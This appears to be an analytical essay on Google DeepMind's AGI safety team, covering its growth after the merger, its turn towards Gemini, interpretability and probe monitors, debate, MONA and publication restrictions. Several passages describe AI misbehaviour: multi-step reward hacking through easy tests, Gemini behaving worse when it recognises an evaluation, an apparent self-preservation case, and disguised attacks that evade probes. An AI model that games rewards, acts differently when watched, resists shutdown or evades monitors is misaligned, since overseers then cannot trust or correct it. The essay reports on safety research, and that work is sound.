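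Even so, the team nearly doubled while Google was racing to release Gemini, which counts against the simplest fear about the merger, that the company wanted to run down its long-term safety research. The count also excluded the people who trained Gemini to avoid everyday harms, so Google did not produce the increase by relabelling them as AGI researchers. Frontier Safety is harder to classify because its staff tested each new generation of Gemini. ASAT did not say how many of its recruits had gone there.

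### How far the merger explains the growth

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023, when about 30 per cent of the year had passed. ASAT gave only an annual figure for 2023, so some of the 39 per cent may predate the merger. Recruitment is also slow. In 2022 the two teams were willing to wait up to a year for a successful applicant to start, and Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that selection alone usually takes at least a couple of months. Some people who arrived after the merger had probably accepted their jobs before it, perhaps even before the release of ChatGPT.

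The 2024 figure is better evidence about the merged unit because the period it covers began more than eight months after the merger was announced. By then Google DeepMind had released the first Gemini models, and whoever approved new safety positions was under product pressure. The team kept growing at least as fast as before.

Some of the growth may also have come from transfers, which ASAT did not separate from new recruits. Researchers may have moved from Google Brain, or from governance or ethics teams when Frontier Safety took shape. Such a transfer would have made ASAT larger, but it would have increased the number of people at Google working on AGI safety only if the person had previously done something else.

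Shah said that he had chosen one specific but arbitrary definition of the team for the growth figures, and that he expected other definitions to give similar results. That is plausible if he applied the same definition at each date, but mixing definitions would be misleading. Comparing the wide count for the start of 2023 with the narrow count for August 2024 would make the team appear to have barely grown, from 26 to 30. Comparing the narrow count for the start of 2023 with the wide count for August 2024 would make it appear to have tripled, from 16 to 50.

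These counts leave out other groups whose work bears on safety, including the much larger AI Responsibility team, and researchers whom ASAT supervised but Google did not employ. By early 2025 about ten members of the team were doing substantial mentoring outside the company. Over the previous year they had supervised around 50 external researchers, as many people as the team itself had under the wider definition. Most of these researchers were presumably early in their careers, and few would have had the access to Gemini that makes a post inside the company valuable.

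### The team's share of Google DeepMind

The evidence is much worse on whether safety kept pace with the rest of the laboratory. ASAT's share of the staff rose between January 2023 and August 2024 only if the unit around it grew by less than 90 per cent, and ASAT gave no total for the unit at either date. The merger added all of Google Brain's staff to the unit at once, and Brain had no comparable safety group. ASAT's share of the merged unit was therefore smaller than its share of DeepMind had been, even though nobody had left and no manager had made cuts.

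A comparison meant to measure what Google did after the merger should start with the combined staff of both laboratories in April 2023. But the fall in the safety team's share of staff on the day of the merger is a real change when measuring safety researchers' influence within their organisation, because they had fewer colleagues to persuade in the old DeepMind.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by the same author as the 2022 estimate, estimates that 604 people work full-time on technical AI safety worldwide. In replies to readers, the author put the Google DeepMind figure at 30 and explained that the method was to look at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then make an intuitive guess. One reader thought the team had more than 40 people by then. The author conceded that the number might be too low, because laboratories were growing quickly and some staff worked on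 safety only part-time.

The two outside estimates imply that Google DeepMind's team grew by half between 2022 and 2025 while the field more than doubled, which would have reduced the team's share of all technical safety researchers from about 7 per cent to 5 per cent. But the later list covers more organisations, which inflates the field's growth. The team's own count is also more reliable than the outside estimate of 30 for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's statement that the team already had at least 30 people in August 2024 and was still growing.

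The same analysis gives an annual growth rate of 21 per cent for the number of technical safety researchers, well below ASAT's rates for 2023 and 2024. The comparison is less favourable to Google DeepMind than it seems, because the 21 per cent mostly reflects the appearance of new organisations and is a poor measure of how fast existing teams grew. The model behind it assumes that every organisation has had its present number of researchers since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just started.

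A reader of the 2025 analysis also quoted a claim that DeepMind, like Anthropic, had more than tripled its staff since 2021. The claim had no breakdown, and the merger would account for part of the increase. If the claim is right, a safety team of 20 would have needed more than 60 people to keep its share of the staff, which is above the top of Shah's range for 2024. ASAT could have reached that size by 2025, but nothing it published shows that it did. The team probably grew while its share of the staff fell, though the evidence for this is thin.

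### What limited the team's size

ASAT held another public hiring round in February 2025, for research scientists and research engineers. It wanted mainly engineers at first and expected a more even split later in the year. In 2022 all the posts had been in London, DeepMind's home, but most could now also be in San Francisco, Mountain View (Google Brain's home) or possibly New York. The team was also forming a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, to turn research on the inner workings of models into safeguards for Google's products.

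Shah used the occasion to answer people who doubted that Google took AGI safety seriously. He wrote that DeepMind had employed an AGI safety team since 2016 and had supported its growth throughout, although machine learning researchers and their computing power are expensive. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a foundation and one of the main funders of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on this one team. He had only skimmed the foundation's list of grants, and he left out its two largest AI grants because they were for governance and for influence over OpenAI. Still, the comparison shows that a team of 30 to 50 was large by the standards of the field, though small within Google.

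The fear of crowding out also concerns chips. Shah wrote that a lack of computing power was not holding back any of the team's projects, and that he did not expect this to change. The team was short of people. He guessed that, for increases of up to 25 per cent, adding staff would help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power. Beyond that, he warned, a team can grow so quickly that another recruit does more harm than good. ASAT had grown by 37 per cent in less than eight months of 2024, so it may have been growing nearly as fast as its managers thought sensible. Shah was recruiting when he wrote this and had a reason to present his employer well, but he would also have had to deal with complaints from new researchers if the chips were not there.

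A team can be short of people because good candidates are scarce or because the company will not approve enough posts. Pay alone is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement from 14 August 2026, offers between $174,000 and $253,000 a year plus shares. At the top of that range, 50 engineers would cost less than $13 million a year in salary. Senior researchers, shares and computing power would add considerably to that, but Google had been covering DeepMind's much larger running costs since well before the merger, so it could have afforded a much larger team if it had wanted one and could have found the people.

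Shah thought in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially bigger than his own. Before a wave of departures, OpenAI's team had probably been about the same size as Google DeepMind's. Anthropic is a demanding comparison because its founders made safety the company's central purpose, but it also started more than a decade after DeepMind and had far less money than Google.

### Hiring from late 2025 to summer 2026

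Wiblin interviewed Shah again on 4 December 2025. According to his summary, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time but had some open roles. Shah himself said it was hiring "quite a bit less". Shah's team was looking for an engineer to run tests of dangerous capabilities and write up the results. Google DeepMind's security team, which is outside ASAT, was recruiting engineers for AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they cannot do serious harm even if they are misaligned.

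This remark is the clearest sign in the record that growth had slowed, but it covers only vacancies at one moment. A larger team needs more recruits to grow at the same percentage rate, so Anthropic could have advertised many more jobs without growing any faster. Public advertisements had also become a poorer guide to hiring. Shah said a flood of AI-written applications had made the team less inclined to hold open hiring rounds. The year before, the team had put a trap for language models in an application form, and about 5 per cent of the human applicants had fallen into it.

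Seven months later the team was recruiting openly again. Farquhar and Shah advertised several roles across all of its research areas, mainly in San Francisco and London. These included two relatively new areas, stress testing and deep alignment, which works on training current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to future ones. They wrote that more people would speed up the team's work, so they evidently thought it was too small. Google's advertisement of August 2026 followed within weeks.

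Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, gave neither a headcount nor a growth rate. The 2024 update had reported the team's growth near the top, so the omission may mean that there was less growth to report. It may also be that the team's size had become harder to define. In 2024 ASAT did much of the work on Frontier Safety itself, but by 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, a "huge number of teams across Google" shared it. Their update covers the work of ASAT and its partners, and it would have been difficult to say who belonged in a total.

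That change also limits what a new headcount could show. If ASAT still had 50 people in 2026, Google as a whole would be doing more safety work than in 2024, provided that the other teams set aside time for it. A larger share of that work would also depend on managers outside ASAT, whose main responsibilities might be security, infrastructure or the release of Gemini.

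## The research agenda and its turn towards Gemini

ASAT's research topics changed between 2024 and 2026, as did its size. In August 2024 the team described its three main bets as amplified oversight (its name for scalable oversight), tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability.

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that ASAT was now "fully in the midgame" and focused more on "landing things in production", meaning getting changes into a working product. They said the team had until recently avoided Gemini's current priorities, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

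Shah had defended the old approach in 2024. A reader of that year's update suggested that a company laboratory should concentrate on practical defences for today's models, since it had the models, chips and surrounding systems that outsiders lacked. Shah replied that most of the work of making current products safe had little to do with the problems ASAT studied, especially misalignment. He guessed that doing only product safety work would slow the team's research about tenfold. He wanted ASAT to do some practical work, because it would expose unforeseen problems and because the team would one day have to put its research to use, but he did not want it to be the main work while models were still not very capable.

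By August 2024, ASAT had already decided to stop investing in what it called the science of deep learning, because other work looked more promising. This research, which included Shah's work on grokking, had no practical use in view. Shah had doubted in 2023 that it would benefit alignment, so the decision is weak evidence of product pressure.

### The plan of 2025

ASAT admitted in 2024 that its three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with risk. Even if people could judge a model's behaviour perfectly during training, the model might behave differently in a situation it had never met. The team's rethinking led to "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a long paper that about 30 Google DeepMind staff published in spring 2025. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on its assumptions, explained them in AXRP's *45*, a podcast episode recorded soon afterwards:

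- Developers will go on improving AI much as they do now, with more computing power and with methods based on learning and search.
- AI systems can become more capable than people.
- Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but it may be soon.
- Progress will be roughly smooth in relation to computing power and research effort.
- Progress could still speed up sharply from one year to the next, if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

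Because the team was uncertain when AGI would arrive, it favoured what Albanie called "anytime" strategies, which a company could put into practice at short notice. The team also kept some projects that would make sense only if AGI took longer. It assumed that progress would be smooth, which justified studying present models and dealing with new problems as they appeared. In his December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah said that he usually looked between three months and five years ahead. He thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem with superintelligence.

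Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised the concern that if AI research became very fast, advances might arrive within days of each other, even if each was small relative to the effort behind it. A safety team that relied on testing a model, finding a fault and correcting it might then run out of time.

The plan gives a reason to work closely with the Gemini developers, because a method that must be ready at short notice has to fit the systems Google already builds. It appeared more than a year before Shah and Farquhar's account, so they did not invent the reasoning later to explain a change. But Google DeepMind staff wrote the plan two years after the merger, and nobody can tell how much working there had shaped their view of what was practical.

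### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the best-documented case of a change in the agenda. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely represents a single concept, and many researchers suspected that models store concepts as overlapping patterns spread across the whole list.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to untangle these patterns. It converts the activations into another list, whose entries researchers call latents, and then rebuilds the original activations from it. Training penalises the SAE both for rebuilding them badly and for using many latents at once:

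loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. Researchers hoped that each latent would represent something a person could recognise, such as a question mark, violence or deceit. An auditor could then check which concepts were active when a model gave a suspicious answer. ASAT invested heavily in this idea, and by August 2024 it had published two new SAE designs and released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's freely available Gemma 2 models.

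Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so researchers could not check directly whether SAEs found them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried a practical test instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already enable something that simpler tools could not. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in a user's request.

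The simpler tool was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The weights are learned from labelled examples. For comparison, the team trained probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. The team expected these to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to learn coincidences in the training data.

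The team trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals, and harmless tasks containing alarming words, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous question. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the test set, where 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

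A probe with a single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team applied them to the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, so the SAEs were losing some of the relevant information.

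SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. In an early version of the experiment, a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because the harmless examples included questions while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before the comparison. This probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same clues, so the final scores slightly understate the value of SAEs.

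Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a few latents to capture. Other experiments were also discouraging, however. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many data sets and found that the SAE probes had no consistent advantage. They also found that simpler methods could detect faults in data sets. Two members of the Google DeepMind team took part in that study, so it was not fully independent. Researchers at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

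Later evidence supports the team's decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

The interpretability team moved most of its effort away from SAEs but kept them as one tool among several. It later released a second Gemma Scope for outside researchers. The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for whatever method solves it. In one investigation, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

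### From a yardstick to a safeguard

Smith and colleagues had included the linear probe only as a baseline, but it did so well that they suggested using probes to monitor commercial models with little compute. By January 2026 Google had done this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. Four of the seven researchers on the paper had also worked on the SAE study.

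The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google could use a second language model to check every request, but that might double the cost of running the service. A probe costs almost nothing because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes.

Conditions in a real product turned out to be much harder than those in the earlier experiment. A user can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, including whole codebases. A simple linear probe scores every token and takes the average. If 50 tokens of an attack each score 10 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.0006, which is too low for the probe to flag the attack.

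Kramár and colleagues solved most of this problem by changing how the probe combines its scores. Their chosen design takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so in the example it would still return 10 for the long prompt. They could instead have trained an existing kind of probe on very long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive. The table compares the simple averaging probe, the chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team used as a checker:

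| | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks missed when a model had disguised them as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The best arrangement used both tools. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either tool alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to the language model, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

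In calculating the overall error in the table, Kramár and colleagues chose to give a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack. Attacks are rare, so even a good probe produces mostly false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the chosen probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent on short requests would mean about 70 ordinary requests flagged for every attack. A safety team with no product to protect might have chosen different weights, but it would also have had to deal with many more false alarms than real attacks.

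The probes are a limited defence. The chosen probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against an attacker who keeps adapting. But this case still supports the view that working closely with Gemini helps safety research. A probe that looked almost perfect on short laboratory prompts failed on nearly every long attack, and the team had to solve that problem because it was preparing the probe for a real service.

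Google DeepMind also needed the probes because Gemini had become more capable. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company had once made no attempt to stop jailbreaks, because its models were too weak for misuse to be a serious worry. Outsiders who kept jailbreaking the models had taken their success as proof that the company could not align them. Google started to defend the models once they became strong enough to help an attacker.

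### Deep Alignment

The team's alignment work breaks more clearly with its old policy. The Deep Alignment group works on current Gemini models and helps the Gemini teams adopt its methods. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for this. First, they think current models are probably similar enough to future systems capable of speeding up AI research that progress will carry over. Second, choices made now may affect later models, because developers build on what they already have. Third, if Gemini models soon begin to drive AI research themselves, they are the models that need to be aligned.

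Much of the group's published work concerns post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that merely continues text into a useful assistant. This stage includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of good answers. "SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties" examines how different parts of post-training affect the safety of the finished model, and concludes that SFT drives it. If this is right, whoever chooses the examples has a large influence on Gemini's behaviour. A companion study examines why simple filters fail when used to remove examples that teach bad habits. Another project uses artificially generated documents to teach a model good principles.

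All this is close to the work of the Gemini Safety team. Deep Alignment is supposed to differ by choosing projects whose methods are likely to work on future systems, but nobody can test that yet. A manager who wanted more help with Gemini and a researcher who worried about AGI could easily agree on the same project for different reasons.

The reporting line makes this a real possibility. By December 2025 Anca Dragan, Shah's manager, was helping to lead Gemini post-training. Shah presented this as an advantage because she had considerable influence when he needed to raise a concern. It also meant that the person above ASAT was responsible for the part of the product that Deep Alignment set out to change.

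Shah's views in that interview did not fit well with the reasons he gave seven months later. He said that the success of alignment methods on current systems gave little evidence about future ones, because current models did not yet pose the problems that worried him, such as arguments too difficult for people to follow. He also thought AI systems might take about a decade to match human AI researchers.

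The two positions can be reconciled. A method may carry over from today's Gemini to the next few generations without showing how to control a system far beyond human ability. A team can also prepare for AGI to arrive early without thinking it likely. Shah spoke only for himself in the interview, whereas the 2026 account describes a team. He may also have changed his mind, since AI systems improved a great deal in those months.

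### Research without an immediate use in Gemini

ASAT continued to work on debate between AI systems. The theory had a known weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a question into many smaller claims, only one of them false, and arrange them so that neither side can identify the false one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers as an example. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose debater A claims such a number is prime and splits the claim into 100 parts, each stating that the number has no factors in a particular range. Debater B knows that at least one part is false but cannot say which. Under the older rules, B has to choose one part to attack, and will probably choose a true one and lose.

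Under the new rules, B estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to choose between them, and might say 99 per cent for every part. Debater A must then identify an unreasonable estimate. A cannot do so, because A does not know where the flaw is either, so the trick that protected the dishonest argument now prevents A from defending it.

This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it gave Google nothing to put into Gemini. It did complete planned work on this problem, which ASAT had mentioned as unfinished in August 2024. According to Shah and Farquhar, most of the effort on amplified oversight now goes into debate experiments, which the team has not yet published.

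The team persisted with debate although its early experiments had gone badly. In 2024 it reported that weak judges who heard a debate often did no better than weak judges who heard none, and that stronger debaters improved the verdicts only slightly. It blamed the judges and planned to train better ones. The team moved on from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because of disappointing results. One difference is that a method that needed fewer resources had already beaten SAEs at their task, whereas nobody had a proven way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

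Another project, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), dealt with reward hacking that takes more than one step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Shah explained it with the example of a system that has to write tests for a program and then write the program.

Suppose the system cannot write a fully correct program. It earns 0 if it writes thorough tests, because its program fails them, and 1 if it writes tests easy enough for its program to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) passes the final reward back to the earlier steps, so the system learns to write easy tests.

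MONA scores each step separately. An overseer might give thorough tests 0.9 and easy ones 0.3 as soon as the system has written them, and nothing that happens later changes those scores. This makes the optimisation short-sighted, or myopic, but the approval is far-sighted because the overseer considers whether each step is likely to help later. The system no longer gains from writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed how the two steps fitted together.

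The experiments covered this kind of programming task, loan application decisions and a simple grid game. Process supervision, the general idea behind MONA, was already old. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the main contribution was showing that it worked with existing language models, which as far as he knew no experiment had shown before. MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step.

MONA can also limit a system's performance, because an overseer who judges each step in advance will reject a brilliant move that looks foolish. AlphaGo could not have surpassed human players if people had judged every move. Shah accepted that some loss of performance was unavoidable, because a brilliant idea and a clever cheat can look the same to an observer. The system could reduce the loss by explaining its plans. He speculated that MONA might even improve current models, since feedback on each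 step is more informative than a single score at the end, but this would require much more human effort. He thought companies might plausibly adopt it if multi-step cheating became a serious problem.

ASAT also continued to do theoretical work with no obvious use to other teams at Google, including a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. A larger project concerned chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Shah argues that it is worth reading because information in current models passes through the layers in one direction, and a result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it down as a token. A model that has to reason through many steps must therefore leave some trace in the text.

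The team devised a measure, opaque serial depth, of how many steps a given model design could take without writing anything. Shah thought a company could use it to limit hidden reasoning, though he preferred a standard for the whole industry. Such a limit could one day stop Google from building a more capable model, but it would sacrifice little capability now, because attempts to let models reason in a form people can't read have often made them worse. Once people can no longer follow the written reasoning, the team plans to rely on AI control.

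### Changing one part of Gemini

Shah gave a practical reason why so much of the team's effort now goes into implementation. Google has to produce a single set of model parameters and run it on a single system. The result must follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, answer quickly and speak many languages, and Shah guessed that there were about 100 such requirements. Improving one can unexpectedly damage another. If a set of training examples made Gemini safer but, for no obvious reason, worse at an unrelated task, the developers could not use those examples.

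As a result, the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, even when it wants to make many. Shah advised outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, although he did not think they were. Anyone who wants a change should specify what the company needs to do and show that it will not compromise its other requirements. The same applies to colleagues inside the company, so having a good idea is only a small part of the work.

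Developers can add a data set, a new test or a monitor fairly easily, and filters outside the model are easier to update than the model itself. A method will probably fail if it makes users wait longer for an answer or requires several teams to change their systems together. Probes were hard to adopt because they read Gemini's internal activations, and Shah and Farquhar write that installing them affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. The team has also built AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how a safety technique has changed its behaviour, which helps researchers notice side effects early.

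These difficulties changed the kind of person ASAT wanted to hire. Shah said in December 2025 that over the past year or two the team had come to need more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research, although the team still valued good judgement about research. He said the team already had plenty of ideas and that putting them into practice was harder.

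### The causes of the change

Shah's account of the hiring fits the fear that product work would crowd out long-term research. Researchers with long-term interests had turned to the needs of the current product, and their team was recruiting engineers to help. ASAT's reasons may be sincere and still be influenced by its position in the company. People who work next to the Gemini developers every day will tend to notice problems with Gemini, and the company is likely to thank them for solving those problems.

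For SAEs, the failed experiments are a sufficient explanation. The team published results that contradicted its predictions and reflected badly on work it had invested heavily in, and other researchers obtained similar results. Product pressure may have influenced the team's decision to judge SAEs by whether they were immediately useful. But Kantamneni and colleagues, whose group included academics with no product to sell, also compared SAEs with simple practical methods.

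The change in alignment work is harder to explain, because no published experiment showed that the old approach had failed. ASAT had avoided Gemini's priorities partly because they took so much effort, and Shah's description of the 100 requirements suggests that they still did. But the team had changed its opinion of how much it could learn from current models. Shah's 2024 condition counts in the team's favour, since models had become far more capable by 2026. However, he had not said how capable they would need to be, so the team could decide when the condition was met.

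A record of how staff spend their time would help settle the matter, but ASAT has not published one. If Shah's 2024 guess is right and practical work advances AGI safety at a tenth of the usual rate, a team that moved half its people to such work would lose about 45 per cent of its research progress. The loss would be much smaller if Deep Alignment chooses its projects well, and there might be none if current models are a good guide to the next ones.

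The timing suggests that the merger by itself was not enough to redirect the research. Sixteen months after Google announced it, with several Gemini models already released, Shah was still publicly arguing against making practical safety the team's main work. A manager who only wanted more people on Gemini would have had reason to move ASAT's researchers in 2023, when Google was furthest behind OpenAI. The team turned to Gemini later, once the models were capable enough to be dangerous and Google was much stronger in the market.

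## Publication rules and the record of published safety papers

Outsiders know ASAT's research mainly through the papers and posts that Google has let its staff publish. If Google has become stricter about publication, the public record could shrink or become more flattering even if the research has not changed. Anyone measuring safety research by counting papers therefore needs to know the publication rules.

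Neither laboratory published everything before the merger. Google Research had its review of "sensitive topics", and Hassabis had begun to argue for less openness.

### Products before papers

About three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told a quarterly meeting of Google's research division that it had to change how it published. He had run the division like a university for years, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading them. Google would now share a paper only after turning the work into a product. *The Washington Post* reported this in 2023, citing two anonymous people who knew about the meeting. Slashdot reprints the central passage.

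Dean spoke about two months before Google announced the merger, so the merger cannot have caused the change. His division included Google Brain but not DeepMind. Brain's researchers therefore probably brought this instruction into the merged unit and remembered the much freer system that preceded it.

It is unclear how strict the instruction was. The Post reported that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into a product. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relies on the Post's report, describes a milder rule, under which Google would first take the opportunity to use the findings in its products. The difference matters for safety research because much of it can't be turned into a product. The strict rule would keep a mathematical proof about debate between AI systems secret indefinitely, while the milder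 one would let Google release it once someone had checked that it had no commercial use.

Google DeepMind's later practice fits the mild version better. In 2025 it published such a proof in its work on prover-estimator debate. The paper on Gemini's probes did follow the order Dean had asked for, since Google was already running probes when the paper came out in January 2026. But researchers could hardly have described the probes in a working product any earlier. Companies also have a good reason to wait before publishing security flaws, because they may need time to fix them before attackers read about them.

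### The review process reported in 2025

Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris described a more elaborate system in the *Financial Times* on 1 April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months. Márquez and Mora explain in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delay applied to work on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" or sensitive. One current researcher doubted that the company would release something like the transformer paper today.

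The most important claims for safety research concern unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' statements that the laboratory had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A wish to protect Google's lead would explain withholding results about Gemini, but publishing a competitor's faults ought to help Google. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would publish flaws in Google's models in return, or they may have wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses. In late 2023, however, a DeepMind team and several universities did publish an attack that made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, including personal information, as CXOToday reported.

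According to a summary of the article on the personal site joshuaberkowitz.us, Google DeepMind replied that the rules saved researchers wasted effort by showing them early on which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both statements could be true without answering the complaint, since a laboratory could publish hundreds of papers and still suppress the few that embarrassed it. Early guidance may even make suppression harder to see. A researcher who learns in the first week that Google will never publish a project will probably choose another one, which leaves no blocked paper to report.

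Seven sources, some of whom still worked at the laboratory, are a reasonable number for a newspaper story but a very small fraction of a unit with thousands of employees. The later accounts all repeat that article, so they do not confirm it.

An embargo can also make a delay look like a drop in output. Suppose a group finishes two papers a month, and in January its managers start holding every new paper for six months. The group publishes nothing until July, and it publishes 12 papers that year, compared with 24 the year before. The next year it publishes 24 again. Someone who compared only the year of the embargo with the year before it would conclude that the group's output had halved, although every paper was eventually published.

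### Carlini's account of the approval process

A month before the newspaper's report, Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher, made a similar complaint under his own name. He studies adversarial machine learning, the search for ways to attack AI systems so that developers can learn to defend them. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) describes the merger as the most important change in those seven years. He no longer believed that DeepMind's leaders supported the kind of security and privacy research he wanted to do, and he found it considerably harder to get a paper approved. He had no complaint about his colleagues or immediate managers.

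Carlini thought that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He also wanted to write for other scientists, without promotional language or legalistic hedging. This suggests that the reviewers wanted to change the wording of papers as well as delay them, though he chose not to publish the details of his internal complaints.

He warned outsiders not to infer from his list of publications that he had published without trouble. He had written those papers only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". Anyone measuring Google DeepMind's openness by counting papers would count each of his as a success and miss any paper that a junior colleague gave up on because they had less confidence or less chance of another job.

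Carlini may have judged the merged unit harshly, because he was about to work for a competitor and had fond memories of Brain. He also said that approval had become harder over "the past several years", which probably included some time before the April 2023 merger. Dean's instruction and the general alarm over ChatGPT could have made approval harder during that earlier period.

Carlini's reasons for choosing Anthropic show that a company can keep other work secret and still be open about safety. As he understood it, Anthropic did not publish how it trained its best models or designed its products, but it did publish safety research because it thought safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special assurances and did not know whether others could get them. By contrast, Google DeepMind reportedly restricts publication of "strategic" work on generative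 AI, a category that could easily include safety research such as a paper on how to break into Gemini.

Carlini's evidence shows that tighter publication approval affected security and privacy research, which many people count as safety research, but not that it affected ASAT. He does not mention alignment papers, and ASAT had no adversarial robustness specialists when it reported its size in 2024.

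ASAT continued to publish awkward results. In 2025 its researchers reported the failure of sparse autoencoders, and in the later paper on probes they acknowledged that probes often miss disguised attacks. Shah and Farquhar also list a study called "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". The team had noticed this problem while testing Gemini, which sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, apparently because it took the test to be about strategic skill rather than alignment.

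That explanation is fairly reassuring, as was the team's explanation of a model's apparent self-preservation. Both may simply be what the researchers found, but the public record would look the same if a reviewer approved worrying observations only when they came with a harmless explanation. The probe paper is better evidence of openness because it describes a weakness that remained unsolved.

### Eighty papers on large-scale risk

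*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This scope is close to technical AGI safety and leaves out most work on bias, privacy and the harms of products already in use.

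They went through the three companies' websites by hand. They also searched a public archive of preprints, papers that researchers release before peer review, for titles with certain safety terms and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the single category that fitted it best. The three companies together had 80 papers:

| Subject | Aim of the research | Papers |
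|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Help people judge work that they find hard to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Understand a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable under attack or in unfamiliar situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a tendency to acquire power | 3 |
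| Honest AI | Make a model report what it has learned accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with stronger guarantees than present methods allow | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

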